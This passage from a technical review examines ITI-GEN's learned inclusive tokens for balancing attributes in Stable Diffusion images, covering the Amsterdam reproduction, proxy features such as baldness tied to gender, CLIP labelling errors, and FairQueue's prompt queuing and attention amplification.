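Skipping it makes ITI-GEN quick to train. Zhang and colleagues trained one attribute in about five minutes on a single A4500, a workstation graphics card. Gallo Fernández and colleagues used a faster A100 and up to 200 images per category, and training took them between one and five minutes, depending on the source of the images.

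The second benefit, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the tokens transfer between image models. They show the tokens working in ControlNet, which takes an additional input such as a body pose, and InstructPix2Pix, which edits an existing picture according to an instruction. Both build on Stable Diffusion, so this is a fairly mild test of transfer. *LightFair* (2025) tested ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it lowered a gender-bias score from 0.73 to 0.39 but slightly reduced the match between image and text.

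There is less evidence for newer model designs. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 3, using prompts that name professions. Its fairness score for gender is twice the share of the rarer gender, so 1 means an even split. The score rose from 0.167 for the plain model to 0.27 with ITI-GEN, so the rarer gender went from about 8% of the people to about 14%. Prompts that named the gender in words reached 0.732.

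This apparent failure of ITI-GEN may not be a test of the original method. Fu and colleagues describe ITI-GEN as extracting gender-related embeddings from images and adding them to the prompt's embeddings, but the original method, by Zhang and colleagues, never puts an image embedding into a prompt. Also, Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP with other text encoders, so tokens made for one CLIP encoder would reach only part of the model.

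Leaving the image model out of training also means that no step checks the finished pictures. CLIP's similarity uses a single vector for the whole prompt, whereas the denoiser receives a separate output for every token. Many different sets of token outputs can go with the same overall vector, and therefore have the same losses, even though some of them may lead to poor pictures. Teo and colleagues later traced damaged images to the way the denoiser responds to the learned tokens.

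### Choosing the reference images

By default, Zhang and colleagues pick 25 images at random for each category. They found that using more than ten helped, probably because a larger sample is more varied and its average is less noisy.

Each attribute has its own set of reference images, which are labeled only for that attribute and can come from a different source than the other sets. Covering the 108 combinations of gender, skin tone and age takes 25 images for each of the 17 categories, or 425 images with one label each. A set with 25 images of every combination would need 2,700 images with three labels each, and images of some combinations would be hard to find.

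The reference images come from quite different sources. CelebA has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses and pointy noses. FairFace provides nine age groups. For skin tones, Zhang and colleagues used only 702 faces from FAIR. The synthetic faces led to the best FID, which is a little surprising because FID compares the results with real portraits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the varied backgrounds of real photographs add noise.

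To train tokens for the colourfulness of landscapes, ITI-GEN uses the base prompt "a photo of a natural scene" and images from Landscapes HQ, a collection of nature photographs. It trains tokens for brightness, sharpness and scariness in the same way. The results are sample images, which range from dull to vivid or from peaceful to scary. ITI-GEN states that the experiment isn't meant to show that these photographs are an ideal source.

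If reference images are available for only one category, the image model can generate images for the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a "female" token on photographs of women and images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a headshot of a person". In their evaluation, all the people in the images generated with this token were women.

They also tested how much can go wrong with the reference images before the method fails:

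| Reference images | Attribute | KL |
|---|---|---|
| From four times as many women as men to the reverse | Gender | below 0.000005 |
| With added noise | Gender | 0 |
| Blurred | Gender | 0 |
| One man and one woman only | Gender | 0.0002 |
| Separate sets of 50 images for each attribute | Gender and eyeglasses | 0.0046 |
| The same 50 images for both attributes | Gender and eyeglasses | 0.0050 |

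The first result follows from the method, because ITI-GEN averages the images within each category before subtracting. A category with four times as many images therefore doesn't get more weight. The smaller category just has a less reliable average.

The test with one man and one woman used generated pictures of Brad Pitt and Halle Berry. They differ in skin tone as well as gender, so the tokens may have learned both differences, which a KL divergence for gender can't detect.

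Gender is also a very easy attribute for this kind of test. For "a headshot of a person", plain Stable Diffusion already had a KL of about 0.01 for gender in the same experiments, or a split of roughly 57/43, and writing "man" or "woman" in the prompt reduced it to 0.00005. The results provide little evidence about whether blurred or uneven images would be good enough for a subtle distinction, such as that between the third and fourth skin tones.

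## The Amsterdam reproduction: what held up and what the tokens learned by mistake

Zhang and colleagues claim that ITI-GEN's tokens balance images without hurting their quality, work for scenery as well as faces, and carry over to similar prompts and other image models. They also claim that training takes little compute and that the method can handle several attributes at once. Gallo Fernández and colleagues checked all five claims with the published code in a 2024 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They uphold the first four but reject the claim about several attributes. They also found tokens that had learned a second attribute along with the intended one, even where the balance score was nearly perfect.

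### Single attributes

Both teams ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained tokens for 30 epochs on CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes, but they measured the results differently. Zhang and colleagues used 25 reference images per category and averaged their headline scores over five prompts ("a headshot of a person", and the same for a professor, doctor, worker and firefighter), with 200 images each. Gallo Fernández and colleagues used up to 200 reference images per category and only the "person" prompt, with 104 images per category. They labelled all of their images with CLIP and also had people label those for 14 attributes.

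With 208 images per attribute, KL can change only in discrete steps. A 105/103 split gives 0.00005 and a 106/102 split gives 0.0002, so a difference in the fourth decimal place often comes from only one or two images.

Zhang and colleagues also published scores for the "person" prompt alone, which are the fairer comparison. These are the KL divergences averaged over all 40 attributes:

| Method | Original | Amsterdam, CLIP labels |
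|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Hard prompts | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Hard prompts with negative prompting | – | 0.04 |

The original study and the Amsterdam reproduction report similar results for the plain model and hard prompts, but ITI-GEN's average imbalance is almost three times as high in the reproduction. Its tokens beat hard prompts on 24 attributes in the reproduction, compared with 35 in the original. Negative prompting beat the tokens on 31 attributes, and almost half of the imbalance that remains with negative prompting comes from one attribute, "No Beard".

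Much of ITI-GEN's shortfall seems to come from the labelling. On the 14 attributes with hand labels, ITI-GEN's average KL is 0.080 by CLIP and 0.027 by hand, for the same images. The original average for those 14 is 0.023. So where people looked at the pictures, the original result held up almost exactly on average, though individual attributes vary a lot:

| Attribute | Original | Amsterdam, CLIP | Amsterdam, by hand |
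|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Mustache | 0 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Bald | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.0002 |
| Black hair | 0 | 0.232 | 0.020 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.113 |
| Big nose | 0.0006 | 0.272 | 0.201 |

For mustaches, a KL of 0.281 means CLIP put 178 of the 208 images in one category. The hand labellers put 104 in each, so CLIP must have mislabelled at least 74 images.

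The wording of CLIP's category texts may be part of the reason. Gallo Fernández and colleagues note that the original evaluation script doesn't include these texts. The Amsterdam CLIP scores are also a cruder measurement than the original ones, which were backed by extra classifiers and human checks.

ITI-GEN fails on big noses even when the images are labelled by hand, with a split of about 81/19, although people may well disagree about what counts as big. The other 26 attributes have only CLIP labels. They include the worst scores, 0.56 for sideburns and 0.50 for a pointy nose, which could be real failures or labelling errors.

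Longer training doesn't help much. Gallo Fernández and colleagues also scored the tokens after 10 epochs, again with CLIP. Between epoch 10 and epoch 30, balance improved for 17 attributes, worsened for 17 and stayed the same for six. They also used eight times as many reference images as the original work, but their scores were no better.

The reproduction gives less evidence for the attributes that ITI-GEN is most useful for. It shows sample images for six skin tones and five degrees of colourfulness, which vary as intended even with only ten reference images per category. It also reports an FID of 46.2 for the skin tones and 63.0 for the landscapes, with the landscape score measured against the training photographs. But it gives no KL divergence for skin tone or colourfulness alone, so the evidence for balance on these attributes still comes mainly from the original experiments.

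### CLIP as trainer and judge

ITI-GEN trains its tokens with CLIP, and CLIP also labels whether the finished picture shows the attribute. If CLIP represents an attribute slightly wrongly, the tokens can learn the error and the labels can repeat it. For example, if CLIP places heavy makeup very close to "woman", the makeup tokens might produce women with ordinary makeup, and CLIP might label them as heavily made up.

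The makeup scores fit this pattern. The split is about 65/35 by CLIP's labels but about 73/27 by hand labels. Big lips show a smaller gap in the same direction. However, hand labels showed better balance than CLIP's on ten of the 14 attributes, and the two agreed on gender and smiling. If CLIP's double role made ITI-GEN's results look more balanced than they were, ordinary labelling errors mostly outweighed the effect. The generated images also aren't used in training, so the tokens can't adapt directly to CLIP's labels for them.

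Even on an easy attribute like gender, CLIP's errors shift the measured balance. Teo and colleagues had people label the gender in about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images and compared those labels with CLIP's. CLIP was right 98.7% of the time on average. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", people assigned one gender to 18.6% of the images and CLIP assigned it to 20.3%, overstating the share by 9%. For "a person", where the true split was close to even, the error was only 1.5%.

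A cleaner design uses unrelated models for steering and for counting. D'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (*Debias Anything*, 2026) use SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, to steer images while the model generates them. In tests on face generators, they counted gender and eyeglasses with classifiers trained separately on labelled photographs, then corrected the shares for the classifiers' error rates with the formula from Teo and colleagues. They couldn't make this correction for race because their photographs had no race labels for estimating the error rates.

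### Several attributes at once

The two studies disagree most about combinations. Gallo Fernández and colleagues generated 104 images for every combination of categories and labelled them with CLIP. The KL divergences compare the result with an even split over all combinations:

| Method | Gender and age | With eyeglasses | With smiling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-GEN, original | 0.0001 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
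| ITI-GEN, Amsterdam | 0.051 | 0.379 | 0.356 |
| Hard prompts, original | 0.004 | 0.399 | 0.476 |
| Hard prompts, Amsterdam | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Negative prompting, Amsterdam | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

If the images filled n of the 16 combinations evenly and left the others empty, the KL would be ln(16/n). On this reading, a KL of 0.356 corresponds to about 11 combinations, and the original 0.094 to between 14 and 15. Negative prompting covers practically all 16.

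CLIP's errors alone can't explain this gap, because CLIP also labelled the negative-prompting images, and those labels were almost perfectly balanced. The failure is also visible in the sample pictures made with the four-attribute tokens, where old and young people look nearly the same and many people who should have glasses don't.

In the Amsterdam reproduction, even ordinary hard prompts did far better than the tokens, which is odd given how badly hard prompts handle "without eyeglasses". A combined KL is never lower than the KL of any single attribute in it. Hard prompts scored 0.39 for eyeglasses alone, so a combined score of 0.033 means the longer prompts produced people without glasses much more reliably. Perhaps those prompts didn't mention glasses at all instead of negating them, but this is a guess.

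One possible reason for ITI-GEN's failure is its training objective. The direction alignment loss compares only averages over the combined prompts, not individual combinations. If the "glasses" and "no glasses" prompts differ correctly for men but are identical for women, the average difference is half the men's difference and points in the same direction. The loss ignores length, so it is zero, and every "woman with glasses" prompt can fail without any penalty.

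Combinations are also the reason why training gets slow. Every training step builds and encodes one prompt for each combination, so N yes-or-no attributes need 2^N prompts per step. Each attribute also brings its own reference images, so the number of steps per epoch grows in proportion to N. The work spent on encoding prompts is therefore proportional to

N · 2^N

This is 2 for one attribute, 64 for four and 10,240 for ten. Adding the second attribute quadruples the work, and adding the tenth slightly more than doubles it. If a run with one attribute took one minute and did nothing but encode prompts, a run with ten would take about three and a half days. The real figure would be lower because part of that minute goes to encoding reference images, and that work grows only in proportion to N. Gallo Fernández and colleagues timed three runs for each number of attributes and found the same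 kind of exponential growth, which they write as O(N·e^N).

Training time grows only quadratically with the number of categories in an attribute. Methods that handle attributes separately avoid the exponential growth that comes from adding attributes. *FairGen* (2024), for instance, uses one small add-on network per category, so ten yes-or-no attributes need 20 networks.

### Image quality according to FID and to people

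On image quality, the reproduction favours ITI-GEN even more than the original if FID is the measure. Each Amsterdam score uses 5,040 images, and the last column shows how often people preferred a method's image to ITI-GEN's:

| Method | FID, original | FID, Amsterdam | Preferred to ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 67.40 | 78.34 | – |
| Hard prompts | 69.9 | 70.55 | 52.24% |
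| Hard prompts with negative prompting | – | 65.08 | 56.58% |
| ITI-GEN, CelebA references | 60.38 | 54.86 | – |

ITI-GEN's lead over the plain model grew from 7 points to more than 23. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suggest that different random seeds may explain why their ITI-GEN score is better than the original.

In the human comparison, people saw two images of the same category side by side, one from each method, and chose the one with higher quality. The 52% for hard prompts corresponds to 373 wins in 714 comparisons, and the 57% for negative prompting to 404 in 714. Random choices would often give results between about 46% and 54%, so 52% is close to a tie, while 57% is a small but clear preference.

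ITI-GEN scores ten points better than negative prompting on FID, but people prefer the images from negative prompting. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suggest that CelebA, the dataset from which ITI-GEN learned its tokens, may resemble FFHQ, the reference dataset for FID. The tokens could then improve FID by making images look more like the photographs in these datasets, whether or not people find them better.

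This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In the original experiments, tokens learned from synthetic faces had a better FID than tokens learned from CelebA, even though computer-generated faces should resemble FFHQ less than celebrity photographs do. FID may also differ from human judgments because it scores a whole set of images, and so rewards variety as well as image quality, while people judged one pair at a time. d'Audiffret and colleagues also cite earlier findings that FID can rank diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, in the wrong order. The FID lead is therefore weak evidence that ITI-GEN's images look better than those from negative prompting.

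### Bald men and women with hair

By hand count, the "bald" and "not bald" tokens are among ITI-GEN's best results, with a KL of 0.0002. But in the reproduction's samples, the "bald" tokens produced only men and the "not bald" tokens produced only women. The tokens had learned gender as a proxy feature, a property that stands in for the intended one because the two occur together in the reference images.

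The usual scores can't detect this. If every image follows the pattern, half the people are bald and half are women, so both attributes are balanced. But the only people shown are bald men and women with hair, so someone who used these tokens to balance baldness would never see a bald woman or a man with hair. The KL over the four combinations is ln 2, or 0.69.

ITI-GEN still generated no bald women when Gallo Fernández and colleagues added gender tokens, even though it then had a separate prompt for each of the four combinations of gender and baldness. The same image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, did generate bald women with negative prompting, so the learned tokens cause the failure. The same problem occurred with beards and mustaches, and negative prompting solved it for mustaches and partly for beards.

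Most of the bald people in the reference images are men. To test whether this was the cause, Gallo Fernández and colleagues turned to eyeglasses, an attribute whose tokens normally combine well with gender. They trained the eyeglasses tokens on three different reference sets and used the same full set of gender images each time:

| Reference set | Photos with eyeglasses | Photos without eyeglasses | Result when combined with gender |
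|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Men and women | Men and women | All four combinations appear |
| Gender-confounded | Men only | Women only | "Women with eyeglasses" are men |
| Men only | Men only | Men only | All four combinations appear |

They hand-labelled 104 images for each reference set. The confounded set recreated the baldness problem in an attribute that had worked before. The third row is more surprising, because tokens trained without any photographs of women could still put glasses on women. So the problem arises when the two categories differ in something other than the attribute, and a lack of diversity alone doesn't cause it.

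### How gender enters the image direction

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that two axes of CLIP's space matter here. Putting glasses on a face moves its embedding by 0.3 along the first axis, and changing the person from a woman to a man moves it by 0.5 along the second. Let m₁ be the share of men among the photographs with glasses and m₀ their share among those without. Taking a woman without glasses as the zero point, the two averages are:

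- eyeglasses: (0.3, 0.5·m₁)
- no eyeglasses: (0, 0.5·m₀)

The image direction that ITI-GEN learns from is their difference:

ΔI = (0.3, 0.5·(m₁ − m₀))

Only the gap between the two shares matters, so a set made up entirely of men works as well as an evenly mixed one:

| Men among photos with glasses | Men among photos without glasses | ΔI | Cosine with the glasses axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (0.3, 0) | 1.00 |
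| 100% | 100% | (0.3, 0) | 1.00 |
| 70% | 40% | (0.3, 0.15) | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0% | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.51 |

In the last row, two prompts that differ only in glasses have a cosine of 0.51 with ΔI, so their direction alignment loss is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Two prompts that differ only in gender have a cosine of 0.86 and a loss of 0.14. Ignoring glasses therefore gives a lower loss than learning them correctly. The loss reaches zero only when the prompts differ in both glasses and gender, in the proportion 3 to 5.

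In a prompt for a woman with glasses, the glasses tokens then push towards "man" and the gender tokens towards "woman". The text encoder isn't linear, so the two won't simply cancel out, but this conflict is roughly why men appeared in place of women with glasses.

Adding photographs from the same source reduces chance differences between the categories but doesn't correct an imbalance in the source itself. With 25 random photographs per category from an evenly mixed collection, the shares of men typically differ by around 14 percentage points by chance, which lowers the cosine only to 0.97 in the example. But if most of the bald people in the collection are men, a larger sample will reproduce that imbalance more closely.

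The remedy is to choose photographs so that both categories have the same share of men, for example by using only men. But this requires a gender label for every photograph, and one of ITI-GEN's attractions is that each photograph needs a label for only one attribute. It also requires knowing in advance which other properties to match. Gender is an obvious one to match when the attribute is baldness, but lighting or clothing style would be easier to miss.

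### Men with heavy makeup

Zhang and colleagues had found the same kind of failure. They chose three attribute combinations with different degrees of overlap in CelebA and presented one as a failure case. Almost everyone with heavy makeup in CelebA is a woman, and ITI-GEN could hardly produce men with heavy makeup. They attributed this to the image model, which they said could hardly generate such pictures because such pictures are rare.

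The baldness experiment casts some doubt on that explanation, because bald women are rare too and negative prompting still produced them. Gallo Fernández and colleagues tested negative prompting on baldness, beards and mustaches but not on makeup, so the image model may still be the limit for makeup. d'Audiffret and colleagues found such a limit with male nurses, who remained hard to generate with Stable Diffusion 1.5 even when their method steered towards men.

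Zhang and colleagues reply that separating attributes is "not the primary concern" of their work. They had noticed that the tokens for skin tone could also change a person's clothing, but they consider this acceptable because ITI-GEN, unlike an image editor, only has to produce the intended categories in the intended proportions. For users who want to keep the clothing and background fixed, they suggest combining the tokens with the editing model InstructPix2Pix.

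That reply works better for clothing than for bald women. If clothing changes along with skin tone, the user still gets all six skin tones. But Zhang and colleagues also argue that adding separately learned tokens implicitly separates the attributes the user has named, and in the baldness test the user had named both gender and baldness, yet one of the four requested combinations, bald women, was missing. They acknowledge among their limitations that ITI-GEN doesn't always work for strongly entangled combinations and that reference images may introduce biases of their own.

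Reference images are probably not the only source of entanglement. d'Audiffret and colleagues steered a face generator towards an even split of eyeglasses using two sentences instead of reference images, one describing a person with glasses and the other a person without them. At the strongest setting, the eyeglasses split improved from about 93/7 to 61/39, but the gender split worsened from 57/43 to 74/26. The link between glasses and gender could come from the generator, which they had trained on CelebA, or from the model that encodes the sentences. If the same applies to Stable Diffusion, well-matched photographs would reduce the problem but not always remove it.

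### Tokens combined with negative prompts

Gallo Fernández and colleagues combined negative prompting with inclusive tokens because negative prompting handles nearly every attribute that has a name, and the tokens can handle attributes without one. In their hybrid, the tokens follow the ordinary prompt as usual, and any attribute that is easy to name goes into the main prompt or the negative prompt as a word.

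They tested this with tokens for age and skin tone and words for eyeglasses. The KL divergence was close to zero, and the FID was comparable to that of ITI-GEN alone, though this was a single experiment with three attributes. Each yes-or-no attribute moved from tokens to words also halves the number of prompts that ITI-GEN has to encode in every training step.

Zhang and colleagues had already shown a simpler mixture, adding a "mustache" token to the hard prompt "a headshot of a young man". They say ITI-GEN isn't meant to replace hard prompts where those already work.

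The hybrid doesn't correct proxy features in the tokens that remain. When Gallo Fernández and colleagues used age tokens with ControlNet, the ages varied as intended, but hair colour, clothing and skin tone could change with them. Users can avoid the problem for baldness or beards by describing them in words, but no words specify the six skin tones, so the result depends on how well the reference images for those tones match in everything else.

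## FairQueue: why learned tokens damage images, and a repair

When Teo and colleagues used ITI-GEN's tokens to generate smiling people with Stable Diffusion 1.4, some pictures showed a dog, several malformed faces or a vague cartoon. They call the number of such pictures moderate but don't give a count. A balance score can miss this damage completely, because a labeller can still classify a grinning cartoon as "smiling".

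The 2024 FairQueue paper traces the damage to the first steps of image generation, so its method keeps ITI-GEN's tokens but leaves them out of those steps.

FairQueue compares ITI-GEN's tokens with hard prompts on smiling and high cheekbones, chosen because hard prompts produce the requested category about 98% of the time for these attributes. Both kinds of prompt started from the same noise. For high cheekbones, the hard prompts gave an almost even split between the two categories, while ITI-GEN's tokens gave about 72/28. The tokens also had worse text alignment (0.595 versus 0.672) and worse FID (86.4 versus 80.3).

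### Unwanted differences between the photographs

Teo and colleagues suspect that the tokens encode more than the smile, because the smiling and unsmiling people in the reference photographs also differ in pose, hairstyle and accessories.

To check this, they calculated the direction alignment loss between the photographs and each kind of prompt, where zero means perfect alignment.

| Attribute | ITI-GEN's prompts | Hard prompts |
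|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| High cheekbones | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Young | 0.04 | 0.47 |

A loss of 0.06 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, and 0.38 to about 52 degrees. The low values for ITI-GEN's prompts show only that training succeeded, since training minimises this loss. The values for hard prompts are more informative, because "smiling" and "not smiling" produce the right expression almost every time yet score poorly as a pair on ITI-GEN's training objective.

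Some of this mismatch might remain even with ideal photographs, because CLIP's training brings an image close to its caption but doesn't require the difference between two captions to point in exactly the same direction as the difference between two images.

Teo and colleagues also plotted the prompts' CLIP embeddings for gender, age and smiling, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. The base prompt and three versions of the hard prompt cluster tightly, and ITI-GEN's prompts lie far outside that cluster. Teo and colleagues argue that this distance makes the tokens more likely to carry unrelated content.

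### Scattered attention and overactive small words

Teo and colleagues examined the denoiser's cross-attention maps at every step, for 500 images per category, because embeddings alone don't show how a prompt damages an image. They added the synonyms "beaming" and "grinning" to the hard prompt so that it had three attribute tokens, like ITI-GEN's prompt. The extra words hardly changed how the hard prompt behaved.

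The maps show two abnormalities with ITI-GEN's prompt. The weight of its learned tokens scatters across the picture or falls on the background, whereas the weight of "smiling" in the hard prompt gathers around the mouth. The words "of" and "a", which should have little to do with the picture, also carry more weight than they do in the hard prompt. By step 15 of the paper's example, the hard prompt has produced the outline of a face, while ITI-GEN's prompt has produced an unrelated shape.

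A separate measure captures each abnormality. For "of" and "a", it is the average weight over all positions in the image. For the attribute tokens, it is the second central moment, which measures how widely a token's weight is spread:

μ = Σ [(x − x̄)² + (y − ȳ)²] · M̃(x, y)

M̃ is the token's attention map, rescaled so its weights add to one, and (x̄, ȳ) is the map's centre of gravity. If a token's weight is split evenly among the four corners of a square, μ is 5² + 5² = 50 when the sides are 10 pixels long and 50² + 50² = 5,000 when they are 100 pixels long.

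Both measures tend to be higher for ITI-GEN's prompts during the early steps. Teo and colleagues found this for smiling, high cheekbones, "chubby" and gray hair. The wider spread is clearest for smiling, which makes sense because a smile belongs in one small part of the picture. For an attribute such as age, a wide spread might be appropriate. The second measure also ignores location, so a token whose weight was concentrated on a small patch of background would score well.

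The extra weight on "of" and "a" is probably a symptom. Both words come before the attribute tokens, so they have the same encoding in both prompts. Their weight can rise only if the tokens after them receive less or the half-finished image is already different. The maps alone therefore can't establish what causes the damage.

### Switching prompts partway through

Teo and colleagues then ran an experiment that separates the early steps from the late ones by changing the prompt after the first 15 of 50 steps:

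| Experiment | First 15 steps | Remaining steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2H | ITI-GEN's prompt | Hard prompt | The picture stays broken |
| H2I | Hard prompt | ITI-GEN's prompt | A sound picture with the attribute |

In I2H, the hard prompt can't repair an image whose overall structure is already wrong. In H2I, the learned tokens that caused this damage do little harm, because once a face is in place, their weight falls on the right regions and they add detail there.

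This is better evidence than the maps because it comes from changing one thing and observing the result. But the paper shows the results as sample pictures and attention maps, without scores for balance or quality. Also, in H2I, the word "smiling" is in the prompt for the first 15 steps, so the smile may come as much from that word as from the tokens that follow. FairQueue removes this second problem by replacing the hard prompt with the base prompt.

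### Prompt queuing and attention amplification

H2I does not work for skin tone or any other attribute that lacks a good hard prompt. But the base prompt is always available, and its embedding is close to those of the hard prompts. FairQueue therefore starts with the base prompt alone, "a headshot of a person", and switches to ITI-GEN's prompt after step 10 of 50. Teo and colleagues call this prompt queuing.

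The tokens now have less time to act, so the attribute may be too weak in the image. FairQueue compensates with attention amplification, which multiplies the learned tokens' attention maps by a factor c, normally 10.

Suppose each of the three learned tokens has a weight of 0.02 at some position near the mouth, and all other tokens together have 0.94. Amplification raises the three weights to 0.2 each. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so the others stay at 0.94 and the total rises from 1 to 1.54. The learned tokens gain influence without reducing the influence of the words in the base prompt.

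The definition of c is ambiguous, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. Teo and colleagues label the run without amplification c = 0, but multiplying by zero would remove the tokens' maps altogether. Their code may multiply by 1 + c instead, in which case the usual c = 10 would scale the maps by 11.

FairQueue uses ITI-GEN's existing tokens without further training. It requires access to the denoiser's internals, so it can't be used with commercial services that accept only text.

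Teo and colleagues chose the two settings using the smiling attribute. They tried values of c from 0 to 12 and switches after 0, 5, 10 and 15 steps. Balance generally improved as c increased, but the pictures got worse when c went above 10. Switching after step 10 gave the best quality, and switching later made the balance much worse.

### Which part of the repair does what

The full comparison for smiling separates the two parts. The splits are conversions from FD, and the hard prompts are included for reference.

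| Method | FD | Split | Text alignment | FID | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt only | 0.211 | 65/35 | 0.681 | 76.9 | – |
| ITI-GEN | 0.124 | 59/41 | 0.605 | 88.6 | 0.557 |
| ITI-GEN with amplification | 0.050 | 54/46 | 0.610 | 89.4 | 0.550 |
| Queuing only | 0.145 | 60/40 | 0.674 | 80.2 | 0.240 |
| FairQueue (both) | 0.069 | 55/45 | 0.674 | 80.0 | 0.284 |
| Hard prompts | 0.008 | 51/49 | 0.672 | 79.8 | 0.323 |

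Queuing repairs the images, and amplification improves the balance. Amplification without queuing gives the best FD of any method that uses learned tokens, but leaves the images as damaged as before. Teo and colleagues warn that this score is misleading, because some of the "smiling" images are smiling cartoons.

The hard prompts match FairQueue on quality and achieve clearly better balance. For an attribute this easy to name, there is little reason to use learned tokens, even with FairQueue's repair.

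FairQueue has a built-in advantage on DreamSim, which measures how far a picture differs from the one the base prompt produces, because FairQueue uses the base prompt for the first ten steps. A low score means that the person and the scene stay much the same, which many users will want, but it isn't independent evidence of better pictures.

### Results for other attributes

Teo and colleagues tested eight more single attributes and five combinations. They used the same 500 starting noises for both methods and repeated the process five times. In each cell, ITI-GEN's score comes first and FairQueue's second:

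| Attribute | FD | Text alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.655 → 0.676 | 78.9 → 78.3 |
| Young | 0.013 → 0.016 | 0.653 → 0.678 | 82.9 → 75.3 |
| High cheekbones | 0.318 → 0.005 | 0.595 → 0.685 | 86.4 → 79.7 |
| Pale skin | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.646 → 0.666 | 101.3 → 97.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.014 → 0.025 | 0.654 → 0.670 | 83.5 → 79.4 |
| Mustache | 0.026 → 0.023 | 0.670 → 0.680 | 85.0 → 80.2 |
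| Chubby | 0.112 → 0.119 | 0.647 → 0.675 | 79.2 → 78.3 |
| Gray hair | 0.286 → 0.266 | 0.640 → 0.669 | 87.3 → 82.2 |
| Gender, young | 0.039 → 0.012 | 0.668 → 0.686 | 72.6 → 71.7 |
| Gender, young, eyeglasses | 0.257 → 0.208 | 0.654 → 0.671 | 65.2 → 61.5 |
| The same with smiling | 0.190 → 0.168 | 0.643 → 0.661 | 65.5 → 60.8 |
| Gender, nine age groups | 0.142 → 0.108 | 0.659 → 0.672 | 58.2 → 58.8 |
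| Gender, six skin tones | 0.166 → 0.116 | 0.670 → 0.686 | 59.6 → 54.7 |

Text alignment improves in every row and FID in all but one. Balance gets slightly worse for eyeglasses, young and "chubby". FD almost doubles for eyeglasses, but the split only moves from about 51/49 to about 52/48. That puts about eight more images per thousand in the wrong category, probably too few for a user to notice.

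Gray hair is a more serious failure, with a split of about 70/30 under ITI-GEN and 69/31 under FairQueue. Better pictures and a tenfold amplification hardly help when a token doesn't reliably produce its category.

The last row matters most for attributes that are hard to name. Gender and six skin tones make 12 combinations, so each should make up 8.3% of the images. Dividing FD by √12 gives the typical deviation from that share, which is 4.8 percentage points for ITI-GEN and 3.3 for FairQueue. FairQueue improves on ITI-GEN, but a combination could still easily end up with 5% or 12% of the images. Teo and colleagues don't report skin tone on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining imbalance comes from skin tone, from gender, or from combining the two.

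They also had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare pairs of images that the two methods had made from the same noise. Three people judged each pair:

| Attribute | Preferred FairQueue's image | FD by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.7% | 0.106 → 0.014 |
| High cheekbones | 97.3% | 0.144 → 0.021 |
| Gender | 67.0% | 0.014 → 0.014 |
| Young | 62.0% | 0.014 → 0.028 |

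The damage is severe for two attributes and fairly mild for the other two. This difference may explain why people in the Amsterdam reproduction preferred hard prompts to ITI-GEN only 52% of the time. That comparison pooled images from different attributes, and if most tokens did as much damage as those for smiling, people would have preferred hard prompts far more often.

The human labels also change the balance scores. ITI-GEN's split for high cheekbones is about 60/40 by human labels, rather than 72/28, and FairQueue's split for smiling is 51/49 rather than 55/45. The labellers could mark an image as "unidentifiable", but the paper doesn't report how often they did, which would have measured the damage directly.

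### Do the photographs explain the damage?

The switching experiments and the ablation are good evidence that the learned tokens damage images early in denoising. The evidence that unwanted differences between the photographs cause this damage is much weaker.

Teo and colleagues tested whether more photographs would help by training the smiling tokens on 2,000 images per category instead of 200:

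| Images per category | FD | Text alignment | FID | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.124 | 0.605 | 88.6 | 0.557 |
| 2,000 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 89.2 | 0.532 |

The larger set of photographs made practically no difference. FairQueue concludes that the photographs may instead need to be chosen carefully, in pairs that differ only in the attribute, and acknowledges that such pairs would be hard to collect for many attributes. A larger sample from the same source preserves any systematic difference between the categories, as with the proxy features in the Amsterdam experiments, so the result is consistent with FairQueue's explanation, but it is equally consistent with the photographs having nothing to do with the damage.

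Other results fit this explanation less well. If a mismatch between photographs and hard prompts caused the damage, the attributes with the largest mismatch should suffer most. Young has a loss of 0.47, almost the same as high cheekbones (0.48) and higher than smiling (0.38), yet people cared least about the repair for Young. The distance between embeddings has the same problem, since the prompts for gender and age also lie far from the cluster of ordinary prompts.

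The type of damage is also odd. Tokens that had picked up pose and accessories should produce people with different poses and accessories, and it is hard to see how they would produce a dog. A dog or a cartoon looks more like the result of language drift, where the prompt stops meaning "a headshot of a person".

ITI-GEN uses a semantic consistency loss to guard against language drift. Teo and colleagues omit this loss from their description of ITI-GEN's training, but they used the original code, so it was presumably active when they trained their tokens. They consider adding a regulariser, a penalty that would pull the learned prompts towards the cluster of ordinary ones, but say, without giving numbers, that it reduced fairness in their experiments.

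If that is right, ITI-GEN's consistency loss is a compromise between limiting drift and achieving balance. With the threshold at 0.8, a prompt can be well outside the cluster and incur no penalty. Raising the threshold would bring the prompts closer together, but at 1 every category would have to share the base prompt's embedding, leaving no difference to represent the attribute. A threshold between 0.8 and 1 might prevent most of the damage with little loss of balance. Teo and colleagues don't show results for a range of thresholds, so their remark doesn't rule this out.

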